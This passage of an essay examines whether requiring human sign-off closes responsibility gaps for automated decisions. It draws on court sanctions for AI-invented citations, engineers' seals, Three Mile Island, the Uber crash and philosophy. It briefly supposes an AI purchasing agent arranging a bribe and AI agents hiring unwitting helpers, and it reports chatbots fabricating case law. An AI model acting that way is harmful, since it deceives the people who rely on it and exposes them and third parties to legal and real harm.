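American courts attach much more to an individual's signature. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every document she files in a federal civil case. By signing, she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as she knows, the legal arguments have a basis in law. A judge who finds she made no such inquiry can reprimand her, fine her or order her to pay the other side's costs.

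In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca checked none of the cases it cited, several of which ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but said that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

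In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers over a motion in which eight of the nine cited cases were fictitious. He imposed a $3,000 fine on the lawyer who had drafted it with an AI tool and removed him from the case. He also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the motion without reading it. Later that year, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a judge in Alabama decided fines were not working as a deterrent. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar, although only one of them had used ChatGPT.

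This is the clearest example of sign-off closing a responsibility gap. The signer has control, because she can rewrite the document or refuse to file it. She can also find out what she needs to know, because checking that a cited case exists takes a few minutes and doesn't require understanding how the chatbot works. A brief might cite 30 cases, which would take an afternoon to check, and her opponent has every reason to check them too. Lawyers also owed this duty long before chatbots existed, so the signer's role wasn't created to have a person to blame for the software.

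The benefits officer would be in a similar position if she had 30 claims a day and a database showing who really earned the wages. She has neither, and she may also lack a lawyer's power to rewrite what she approves.

Requiring lawyers to sign court filings works better for assigning responsibility than for preventing errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who catalogues court cases involving AI-invented material, had recorded several hundred around the world by the end of 2025. The lawyers in those cases filed false citations despite the requirement, but their signatures left little doubt about who had to answer for them.

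A change to Rule 11 also limits how far an organisation can leave responsibility with the person who signs. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed judges to penalise only the lawyer who had signed, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and a firm now normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, even when a junior lawyer signed.

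### The engineer's seal

Engineers in the United States put a personal seal on their plans, and in general they may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The model law on which many states base their statutes defines this as "direct control and personal supervision", so the engineer must direct the work while it is under way. Engineers call sealing a finished design without having directed the work "plan stamping", and a licensing board can suspend or revoke a licence for it.

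The best-known disciplinary case followed the collapse of two suspended walkways at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, which killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had rearranged the supporting rods, which doubled the load on one connection. The engineers approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connection would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, and Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings and relied on Duncan. An appeals court upheld the revocations in 1988. As with the invented citations, the engineers could have found the error with a check that was already part of their job.

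Sealing becomes harder to justify as the volume of work grows. In 1986 the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers ruled that a chief engineer had acted unethically by sealing plans he had not reviewed in detail (Case 86-2). His firm had too many projects for him to review each one closely, so he relied on his trust in his staff. Many engineers complained that the ruling set an impossible standard, and in Case 90-6 the board relaxed it to reflect how large firms work. The chief engineer had hired his staff, helped to set the design requirements and answered their questions as the work progressed. The benefits officer has done nothing comparable for the system, so a council has a weaker case for the same leniency.

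The board applied the same idea to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used one AI tool to draft a report and another to generate plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report's main facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board did not object to the use of AI itself and saw no duty to disclose it to the client unless the contract required disclosure. But it concluded that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. These rulings are advisory, and state boards decide whether to discipline anyone.

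The engineers' standard requires more than a careful review at the end. If an engineer could only approve or veto an AI system's bridge design, that would hardly count as direct control, even if she had a week to consider it. She would need to set the requirements, question the important choices and be able to redo the critical calculations herself.

### Negligence and the error nobody could see

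The mother might also sue for negligence. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and thereby caused her loss. English courts have been reluctant to find that officials running benefit schemes owe claimants such a duty, and tend to expect claimants to use the scheme's own appeals. Even if the duty existed, the officer would have a good defence if she could not have spotted the error, because a reasonable officer would have missed it too.

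American lawyers sometimes express the standard as a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies this formula to a doctor whose AI tool finds tumours from patterns that no human can see. The doctor cannot check the tool's output, so B is effectively infinite and the doctor is arguably not negligent.

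The benefits case gives a less extreme result. Suppose 20 minutes of an officer's time costs £8, a call to the employer always exposes a mistake, and a wrong stop costs the family £1,500 (all invented). With ten wrong proposals in a thousand, P × L is £15 for each claim. A council that approves everything without ringing anyone saves £8 on each claim but exposes the family to an expected loss of £15, so it is negligent under the formula.

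If the officers skim every proposal and ring about the suspicious ones, as in the earlier calculation, about four errors remain among the roughly 944 claims they don't flag. P × L is then about £6.35 per unflagged claim. Ringing about those claims too would cost more than it saved, so nobody has been negligent towards the four families. Not ringing would be negligent if a wrong stop cost more than about £1,900, which it easily could if a family lost its home.

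The council also chooses the precaution in this calculation. An officer who has 30 seconds for each claim can't decide to spend 20 minutes on it, so the failure to ring is mainly the council's. If she is careless within her 30 seconds, the council will usually have to pay for that as well, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence in the course of their work.

Htin argues that a regulator who requires people to do what they can't reliably do is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". But under the formula, failing to take an impossible precaution isn't a breach. Htin also describes a more realistic danger, that a court will know how the case turned out and conclude that the approver should have noticed.

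Htin would put more of the duty on the organisations. A deployer would be negligent if it assigned someone to oversee a system without designing the work around human abilities. Such a design might have a judge write down her reasoning before she sees a risk score, and train staff on how the system fails as well as how it works. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume the developer negligent unless it had followed a recognised safety standard.

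Htin criticizes SB 833, a Californian bill that was still a proposal when Htin wrote. It would require people to monitor AI systems in critical infrastructure in real time and approve the systems' actions before they take effect. Htin objects that laws of this kind require someone to be present without ensuring that she can judge what she sees. On a power grid, where faults can spread within seconds, an approver might have even less time than the benefits officer.

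### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Serious crimes usually require more than carelessness. Suppose an AI agent that handles a company's purchasing proposes to pay a consultant, and a manager approves the payment. The payment is really a bribe that the agent arranged to win a contract.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) explains why it may be impossible to convict anyone. Under English law, a person who helps with a crime is guilty only if she intended to assist or encourage it and knew the facts that made it criminal. The conduct can be trivial: in *R v Giannetto*, the court accepted that a man who learned of a plan to kill his wife could become an accomplice by replying "oh goody". Approving a payment contributes much more than that, so the manager's guilt depends almost entirely on what she knew and intended.

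If she thought the payment was an ordinary fee, her position is much like that of the people Krook is most concerned about, those hired by AI agents for small jobs through online platforms. On one such platform, an agent advertised for someone to meet a man called David at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. A person who carried a package for a criminal on similar terms might have no idea what it was for. The law ordinarily treats someone who uses an unwitting helper as having committed the crime himself. But an AI agent has no legal personality and cannot have a guilty mind, so if no human intended the crime, there may be nobody to convict.

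Krook proposes filling this gap with new offences. Users and hired helpers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind. People who deliberately bypassed an AI system's safeguards would commit an offence that requires intent. A strict offence would produce more convictions, but it could also convict a manager who had read the invoice, asked sensible questions and received convincing answers.

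English law is lenient even towards some people who didn't look. In *R v Rose* (2017), the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of an optometrist who had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly. Images taken that day showed signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid in his brain, and he died about five months later. The court held that the risk of death had to be serious and obvious to a reasonable optometrist with the information she had at the time, excluding anything a proper examination would have revealed. An approver who skipped the one check that would have revealed a deadly mistake could make the same argument, even though most people would blame her for skipping it.

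### Human judgement over the use of force

The rules of war place a duty directly on whoever approves an attack. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but this duty is widely considered binding on all states. Because the duty depends on what is feasible, an officer with hours to spare must check more than a pilot under fire.

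A commander who carelessly approves a wrong target may have broken this rule without committing a war crime, because the International Criminal Court generally has to find intent and knowledge to convict. Commanders can also be guilty if they should have known about their troops' crimes and failed to prevent them. But this requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. In a case involving Sparrow's robot aircraft, a prosecutor would face the same difficulty Sparrow described in 2007. The state that used the aircraft may still have to pay compensation.

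Military policy does not always require anyone to approve each strike. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target before launching a weapon that then selects individual targets on its own. She would be setting rules beforehand, much as the group leader does with her secretary agent.

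International rules may become more specific. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

### Someone to pay and someone to blame

A court can order someone to pay damages without finding her morally at fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. The English Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, which no learner could meet. Lord Denning, one of the judges, accepted that she was not morally at fault but thought she should bear the loss because she was insured.

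A legislature could use the same reasoning to make the council compensate every family whose benefit it wrongly stops, since the council gains from the system, can spread the cost and can improve the records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, similarly makes producers pay when defective software injures people or damages their property, even if the producer was not negligent. Neither rule requires an approver or gives the family a person who deserves their resentment.

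As Kiener argued, punishment is harder to separate from blame. The two lawyers in Wyoming who signed without reading deserved their fines, because either could have looked up the cases that afternoon. A rule that fined the careful officer for the payroll clerk's mistake would give the family a named person who had been penalized, but the officer would have done nothing to deserve the fine.

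## Approvers blamed for decisions made by others

People may blame the careful officer even if no court would fine her. The family, a reporter or her own manager can find her name in the approval log long before anyone works out how a stranger's wages got into the mother's file. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent while the technology appears faultless. This can happen whether or not anyone planned it.

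### What the operators at Three Mile Island could see

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which went roughly as follows:

1. Two maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as its designers had intended.
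2. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed this.
3. The operators had no direct gauge for the cooling water. They judged its level from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the emergency pumps.
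4. The core went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

Elish accepts that switching off the pumps made the accident much worse. But the operators did it because their instruments misled them, much as the file misled the benefits officer. The plant's managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had kept the reactor running. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves to save time and money.

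Two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later recommended better control rooms, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish observes that "human error" in such accounts generally means an operator's error, although designers and managers are also human.

She finds a similar pattern in aviation. Under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it hands over a plane in difficulty and the pilot crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can have failed. An approval step can have the same effect. If the system is working under the council's contract whenever it sends its proposals to an officer, every wrong stop is by definition the officer's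 failure.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed certain commands quickly, while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The New York Times attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that when the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

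The person closest to a failure seems most exposed to blame when the failure makes the news immediately and she appears to have had a chance to stop it. Sign-off creates a record of that apparent chance, even if the approver could have learned nothing from her screen. Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, which is enough to show how this happens but not how often.

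### The driver in the Uber test car

Elish also discusses the case of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car killed on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The death had not yet led to any charges when Elish wrote. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. She didn't approve the car's actions in advance, so this wasn't sign-off in the strict sense, but she had something like a veto, because the car would carry on unless she intervened.

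The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last few seconds. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions each time the classification changed. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system registered that a collision was imminent. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

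Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout, though her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, as Newsday (2023) reported. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

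She was therefore in a much worse position to make excuses than the operators at Three Mile Island. The street was lit, her view was clear, and no instrument told her that the road was empty. But the investigators also found that Uber had made her lapse more likely and had removed several things that might have made up for it:

- About five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars.
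- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, emergency braking alone would have avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.
- Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, the company had nevertheless caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones.
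- It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager.

The NTSB also noted that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system gets better. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the system driving. Under Feinberg's test, a later act is more strongly connected to earlier ones the more it could have been expected. This suggests that her inattention did little to weaken the link between Uber's managers and the death.

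The NTSB doesn't formally assign blame, but it named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

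Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so another county reviewed the evidence. In a letter to the local prosecutor, the Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office didn't explain why. Local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car, and the prosecutor answered that she had had "one job and one job only".

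Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer 2019), while the driver, Vasquez, got a criminal record. Vasquez could have put the phone away, so she isn't a good example of someone blamed for what she couldn't control. If there was an injustice, it was that people who had made the crash much more likely escaped blame. An officer who skims files carelessly under a manager who allows 30 seconds for each would be in roughly the same position.

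Of Elish's examples, the closest to mandatory sign-off is Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal. A driver who checks her mirrors first has made a real decision. If she signals whenever prompted, without checking, her approval adds little to her safety, but the manufacturer can still say that she agreed.

### Oversight rules that protect the agency

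Many governments now require this kind of arrangement for their own algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight gave official guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk-assessment tools that American courts and child-welfare workers use. The documents take three approaches: restricting decisions that a machine makes alone, stressing officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and requiring officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

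Green's first objection is that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He finds that most research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies give them. For example, they defer to wrong advice and judge poorly when to override it. Policymakers seldom cite evidence that oversight works, and those who mention research usually express doubts. Some later studies are more encouraging, especially those in which reviewers could look up the underlying evidence, so "can't" is probably too strong. But it is fair to criticize governments for adopting human oversight without testing it.

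Green's second objection is that oversight rules legitimise flawed algorithms and shift accountability to front-line staff. A council might struggle to defend a system that automatically stops benefits based on bad records. Once an officer has to approve each stop, the council can present the same system as only an aid to human judgement, and critics may stop asking whether the records are good enough. If something goes wrong, the council and its contractor can blame the officer.

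One of his examples is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested for theft in January 2020 after facial recognition software matched his driving-licence photograph to a poor image from a shop's camera. The city's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had done too little to check the match, but that explanation leaves out the department's decision to rely on such software.

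A rule can require human oversight without giving the agency this excuse. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer, and the overseer can't be fined under it. Green's second objection applies best to rules that require only that a person be present.

He would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human checks work. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed that justification and it had been approved. The council might have to publish the share of planted errors that its officers catch when they spend 30 seconds on each claim. If they caught six in ten, residents could object before any family lost its income, and the people who judged that rate acceptable would have put their reasoning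 on record. The public review could become a formality too, because few residents are likely to read a report on error rates in housing benefit.

### How observers divide the blame

Elish and Green rely on real cases, which differ in many ways at once, whereas experimenters can hold the story fixed and change only who did what. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them erred, participants blamed that one more. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less. The benefits case fits the second pattern, because the system made a bad proposal and the officer failed to stop it.

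*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, examines a situation closer to approval. The researchers asked 1,334 American adults to judge a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

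| Share siding with the patient | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56% | 50% | 73% |
| Cancer | 65% | 64% | 79% |

Agreeing with the AI did not significantly protect the radiologist from blame, but participants judged the radiologist considerably more harshly for wrongly disagreeing with it. If people judge benefits officers the same way, an officer who worries about blame has a reason to approve the system's decisions to stop benefits, because she would get into more trouble for rejecting a correct decision than for approving a wrong one. However, the participants read a short story online, while a real jury would hear days of evidence about how the radiologist worked.

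Neither experiment measured whether adding an approver lowers the blame on the deployer. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) provides the nearest evidence, from a laboratory game without AI. One player could divide some money fairly or unfairly, or leave the choice to a second player. Those who received the smaller shares could then punish the others. When the second player chose the unfair division, they punished mainly her, and they punished the first player much less than if he had chosen it himself.

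By analogy, a council probably reduces its share of the blame by having an officer make the final decision. But the second player in the game chose freely and knew exactly what she was choosing. The game doesn't show whether blame also shifts to someone who had 30 seconds to decide and a misleading file, though Elish's cases suggest it can.

A council may escape some of the blame for its software's decisions even when no officer signs them off. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that people in a laboratory experiment escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a decision to a machine than to a person.

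### Responsibility for the approval step

The people who design an approval step are easier to hold responsible, at least for the quality of that step, than an officer working through the queue. In the benefits case, suppose a manager set the target of 1,000 claims a day, a contractor designed a screen that doesn't show how the system matched the wages to the mother, and a team leader required a written reason for every refusal but not for an approval. Each of them affected what the officer was likely to do, had time to think about it, and could have tested the arrangement on known errors. Uber's managers were in a similar position when they gave one person the work of two in a car that didn't warn her of a danger it had detected.

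Sometimes nobody makes these decisions deliberately. When HMRC moved its payroll check, no senior official had the job of asking what would follow. We can still ask who should have given somebody that job, and Jiang and Naumov (2025) work out the logic of this question in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. In their example, a paper submitted to an academic conference goes unreviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, no reviewer is responsible for the failure, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is, which they call second-order responsibility.

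In one formal model, people act in turn, each knowing what the others have already done. A person is responsible for a bad outcome that occurred if she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the people after her did. If no one meets this test, there is a responsibility gap. A person is second-order responsible for the gap if she had an option that would have guaranteed that no such gap arose.

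Their example uses two factories and a polluted river, but the same structure applies to a council and an officer. Suppose the system has wrongly proposed stopping the mother's payments. The council first chooses whether to honour or override refusals, and the officer then approves or refuses.

| Council's choice | Officer's choice | Do the payments stop? | Responsible for the stop | Responsible for the gap |
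|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour refusals | Refuse | No | – | – |
| Honour refusals | Approve | Yes | Officer | No gap |
| Override refusals | Refuse | Yes | No one | Council |
| Override refusals | Approve | Yes | No one | Council |

In the third row, the council isn't responsible for the stop, even though it overrode a correct refusal, because honouring refusals wouldn't have guaranteed the right result. The officer might have approved the stop. But honouring refusals would have guaranteed that someone was responsible for any wrong stop, so the council is responsible for the gap.

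The first of Jiang and Naumov's two results looks reassuring. If everyone acts once, in turn, and some combination of their choices would have avoided the harm, then at least one of them is responsible at some order whenever the harm occurs. The order is never higher than the number of people, so a council and an officer never need more than the second order. If a contractor acted before them, they might need the third. The paper also proves that checking whether a given order is enough becomes harder as the order rises. For order d, the check has 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is a choice". The difficulty hardly matters for two people with two options each, but it would for a large organisation.

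The answer also depends on which options the model includes. If the council could have left the system switched off, it could have guaranteed that none of the system's proposals took effect. The council would then be responsible for the stop itself in every row where the payments stop, and there would be no gap. Describing its choice as one between two approval procedures leaves out the most important decision, which was whether to switch the system on.

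The larger difficulty is that this kind of responsibility requires only the power to prevent the outcome. In the second row, the officer counts as responsible even if she could not have known that the wages belonged to a stranger. The council can therefore meet its second-order duty in the model by giving her a working veto, however little she can find out, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

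A better test would count the officer as responsible only if she also had a fair chance of knowing that she should refuse. If she had only 30 seconds and a misleading file, the case in the second row would become a responsibility gap, and the council would be responsible for creating it. This test comes closer to moral responsibility, but Jiang and Naumov's guarantee no longer holds. If the council gave the officer plenty of time and the payroll clerk then misinformed her, there might be nobody responsible at any order.

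### Whether misplaced blame is a gap

A defender of sign-off can reply that the moral crumple zone is a different problem from the responsibility gap, because blaming the wrong person suggests that someone else was responsible. If Uber's managers should have shared the blame for Herzberg's death, then they met the conditions for responsibility and prosecutors failed to pursue them.

This is right about Uber, and probably about Three Mile Island. But blame can be misplaced even when nobody deserves it, as when villagers accuse a neighbour of burning down a barn that was struck by lightning. The careful officer could be in the neighbour's position if the council was careful too. Blaming her doesn't close the responsibility gap, and people who think they have found the culprit may stop looking for the cause of the records error.

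Where the reply works, it also weakens the defender's case. If the managers were to blame all along, there was no gap for the approver to close, and adding her let them shift blame onto her. A defender can still say that the fault lies in how courts, newspapers and employers treat approvals, and that they could learn to ask who set the workload before they ask who approved the action. Until they do, a council that introduces sign-off can expect the officer to take blame that belongs to others, which she may never have agreed to do, unlike the volunteers Champagne and Tonkens imagine.

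The council could reduce the danger by recording who set the pace, who chose what the screen shows, and who decided what happens to officers who refuse. It could then give the family those names along with the officer's, so that the mother has a better chance of blaming the right person, if there is one.

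## Arguments that there was no gap to fill

Many philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist or think the worry about them is exaggerated, though the family seems to face one if the council and the officer were both careful. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who are concerned. Mandatory sign-off is a remedy for the third group's concern. If either of the other groups is right, a council doesn't need an officer's approval to make sure that somebody is responsible, although it may want that approval for other reasons.

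### Responsibility for the risk

Matthias thought nobody could be responsible for what a learning machine does because nobody controls it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) rejects that step with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy. A few minutes into a journey he has a seizure, loses control of the car and badly injures a cyclist. He couldn't steer at the time, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew the danger when he got in. The same reasoning applies to machines:

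1. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if her considered decision helped to cause it and she knew, or should have known, that an outcome of that kind could follow.
2. People who deploy an unpredictable system know, or should know, what kinds of harm it can do, even if they can't tell when or to whom.
3. They decide to deploy it anyway, and harm of that kind follows.
4. So they are responsible for the harm, even if they had no control once the system was running.

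The council fits this description. It can't predict which families will suffer, but wrongly stopping a family's benefits is the most obvious thing that could go wrong with a system for stopping benefits. The argument still allows for a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

Sparrow used child soldiers to explain how a commander might escape responsibility for fighters she doesn't fully control. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) think the comparison supports the opposite conclusion. When two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in 1993, perhaps nobody was fully responsible, assuming the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is plainly responsible for killings by the children his men abducted and armed. That case is easy because Kony wanted the killings,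 so Simpson and Müller add one in which an adult hands a learner driver the keys and lets her drive off alone. The adult isn't excused by the fact that the learner can nearly drive.

Johannes Himmelreich reaches a similar conclusion without giving up the control condition. According to Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, he argues that a commander who can't control a particular harm still controls the risk of it. On his definition, she controls an outcome if it would occur in every relevantly similar situation in which she gave the order, and in none in which she didn't. If she orders a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, she doesn't control whether it bombs this particular truck, because in a similar situation it might have picked another one. But she does control whether it puts anything in the region at risk. Likewise, with the earlier invented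 figures, the council doesn't control whether this mother is among the ten families the system gets wrong, but it does control whether a thousand families face a system that is wrong about one in a hundred of them.

The mother could reply that she wants to know who is responsible for her lost income, not for the risk of losing it. This reply fails when the risk was reckless. A man who fires into a crowd doesn't control whom he hits, but he is responsible for the death as well as the danger. The reply is stronger when the risk was reasonable. Suppose the driver had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive. He knew a seizure was still possible, so he meets every condition in the argument, yet few people would blame him for the cyclist's injuries. So the argument justifies blaming the council only if the risk it took was unreasonable.

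*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also describes an approver, a soldier who gives a drone information about a terror suspect and, after it has searched for him, decides whether it should fire. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone finds the wrong man. The soldier is responsible if he approves the shot, but most people would consider him less responsible than if he had used a pistol, because he relied on the drone's information. An officer who knows that one proposal in a hundred is wrong also takes a risk each time she approves one. But the council had already taken a larger risk by switching the system on. It knew more than she did and was freer to refuse, so her approval adds a second risk-taker.

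### Practices that can adapt

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding each other responsible are flexible enough to deal with AI too. He reasons that we hold people responsible in several ways, such as blaming them and asking for their reasons, and that we adjust these responses to an immense range of people. According to Oimann and Tollon, Mark Coeckelbergh takes a related view because he thinks of responsibility as something we owe to particular people and wants to know how a technology affects them.

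Tigard is right that people who can't find a culprit often settle for an explanation. But if the mother stops looking for someone to blame and asks the council for its reasons, she may get an answer and still have nobody to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say that the council had closed one gap and left another open.

Flexible practices can also change for the worse. A growing number of psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame robots. Oimann and Tollon point out that this is most awkward for philosophers who base responsibility on our reactions, because they have to explain why the robots people blame aren't responsible.

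Sign-off is one way a practice can adapt. A council that introduces it creates a new role and teaches people what to expect of whoever fills it. On Tigard's view there is nothing wrong with that, but the council could adapt in other ways, for example by having a senior manager meet every family whose benefit it wrongly stopped. He gives no reason to think the person who clicks "approve" is the right one to ask.

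### Harms without a culprit

Simpson and Müller argue that nobody is to blame for some machine failures, just as nobody is to blame when lightning kills someone. Their main example is a bridge. Engineers must make it strong enough for specified loads, temperatures and earthquakes, an official checks that they have, and drivers must obey the posted limits. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Setting it means weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the bridge's value, the harm a collapse would do, and who would suffer it.

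If someone drives a seven-ton truck onto a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible for the collapse. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the official too. But if it collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and building for such rain would have wasted money needed elsewhere, the deaths are nobody's fault.

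Regulators have to judge other products over many uses. Suppose no more than one in a thousand people who take the anti-malarial drug mefloquine ought to hallucinate. One patient's hallucinations don't reveal whether the drug meets that standard. Even if it does, Simpson and Müller think the company is responsible for what happened to him and may owe him compensation, because it sold something it knew could cause serious harm. But they don't think it is to blame:

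1. Nobody is blameworthy for failing to do what they were not required to do.
2. The tolerance level is the degree of reliability that morality requires.
3. So if everyone involved met it, nobody is blameworthy for the failures that remain.

The benefits system resembles the drug, since only its record over many claims can show whether ten errors in a thousand is acceptable. For weapons, Simpson and Müller set two conditions. Civilians must face a lower risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human army, and the risk must be as low as the technology allows. A lower total of deaths isn't enough, as they show by comparing policies for a population of 20 million:

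| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Fewer people die under Policy F than under E, but F makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if nobody had done anything. Policy G also treats people unequally, but everyone is safer than before. Simpson and Müller compare G to robots that remove all danger to one side's soldiers and reduce the danger to the other side's civilians. They admit it is hard to say whether real robots would reduce the danger to civilians.

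The same test is useful for the council. Suppose officers working without the system wrongly stopped 15 claims in every thousand (another invented figure), and the system wrongly stops 10. If most of the system's errors come from mixing up people who share a surname, it could resemble policy F despite its lower average error rate. A claimant called Smith might be at greater risk than before, while almost everyone else was safer.

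Sign-off is clearly useful here as a safety device. If an officer who skims every proposal and investigates the suspicious ones can stop six errors in ten at a reasonable cost, the council is at fault for not using her. But her value under this argument comes from the errors she stops, so software that stopped seven in ten would be better.

Sparrow can object that one freak storm is easier to accept than a weapon whose normal use regularly causes deaths that are nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller's argument also requires someone to have set a defensible limit. They hold that governments have a duty to regulate such weapons and are to blame if they don't. Similarly, a council that never measured its error rate could hardly tell the mother that her loss was within an acceptable limit.

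### Doing without someone to blame

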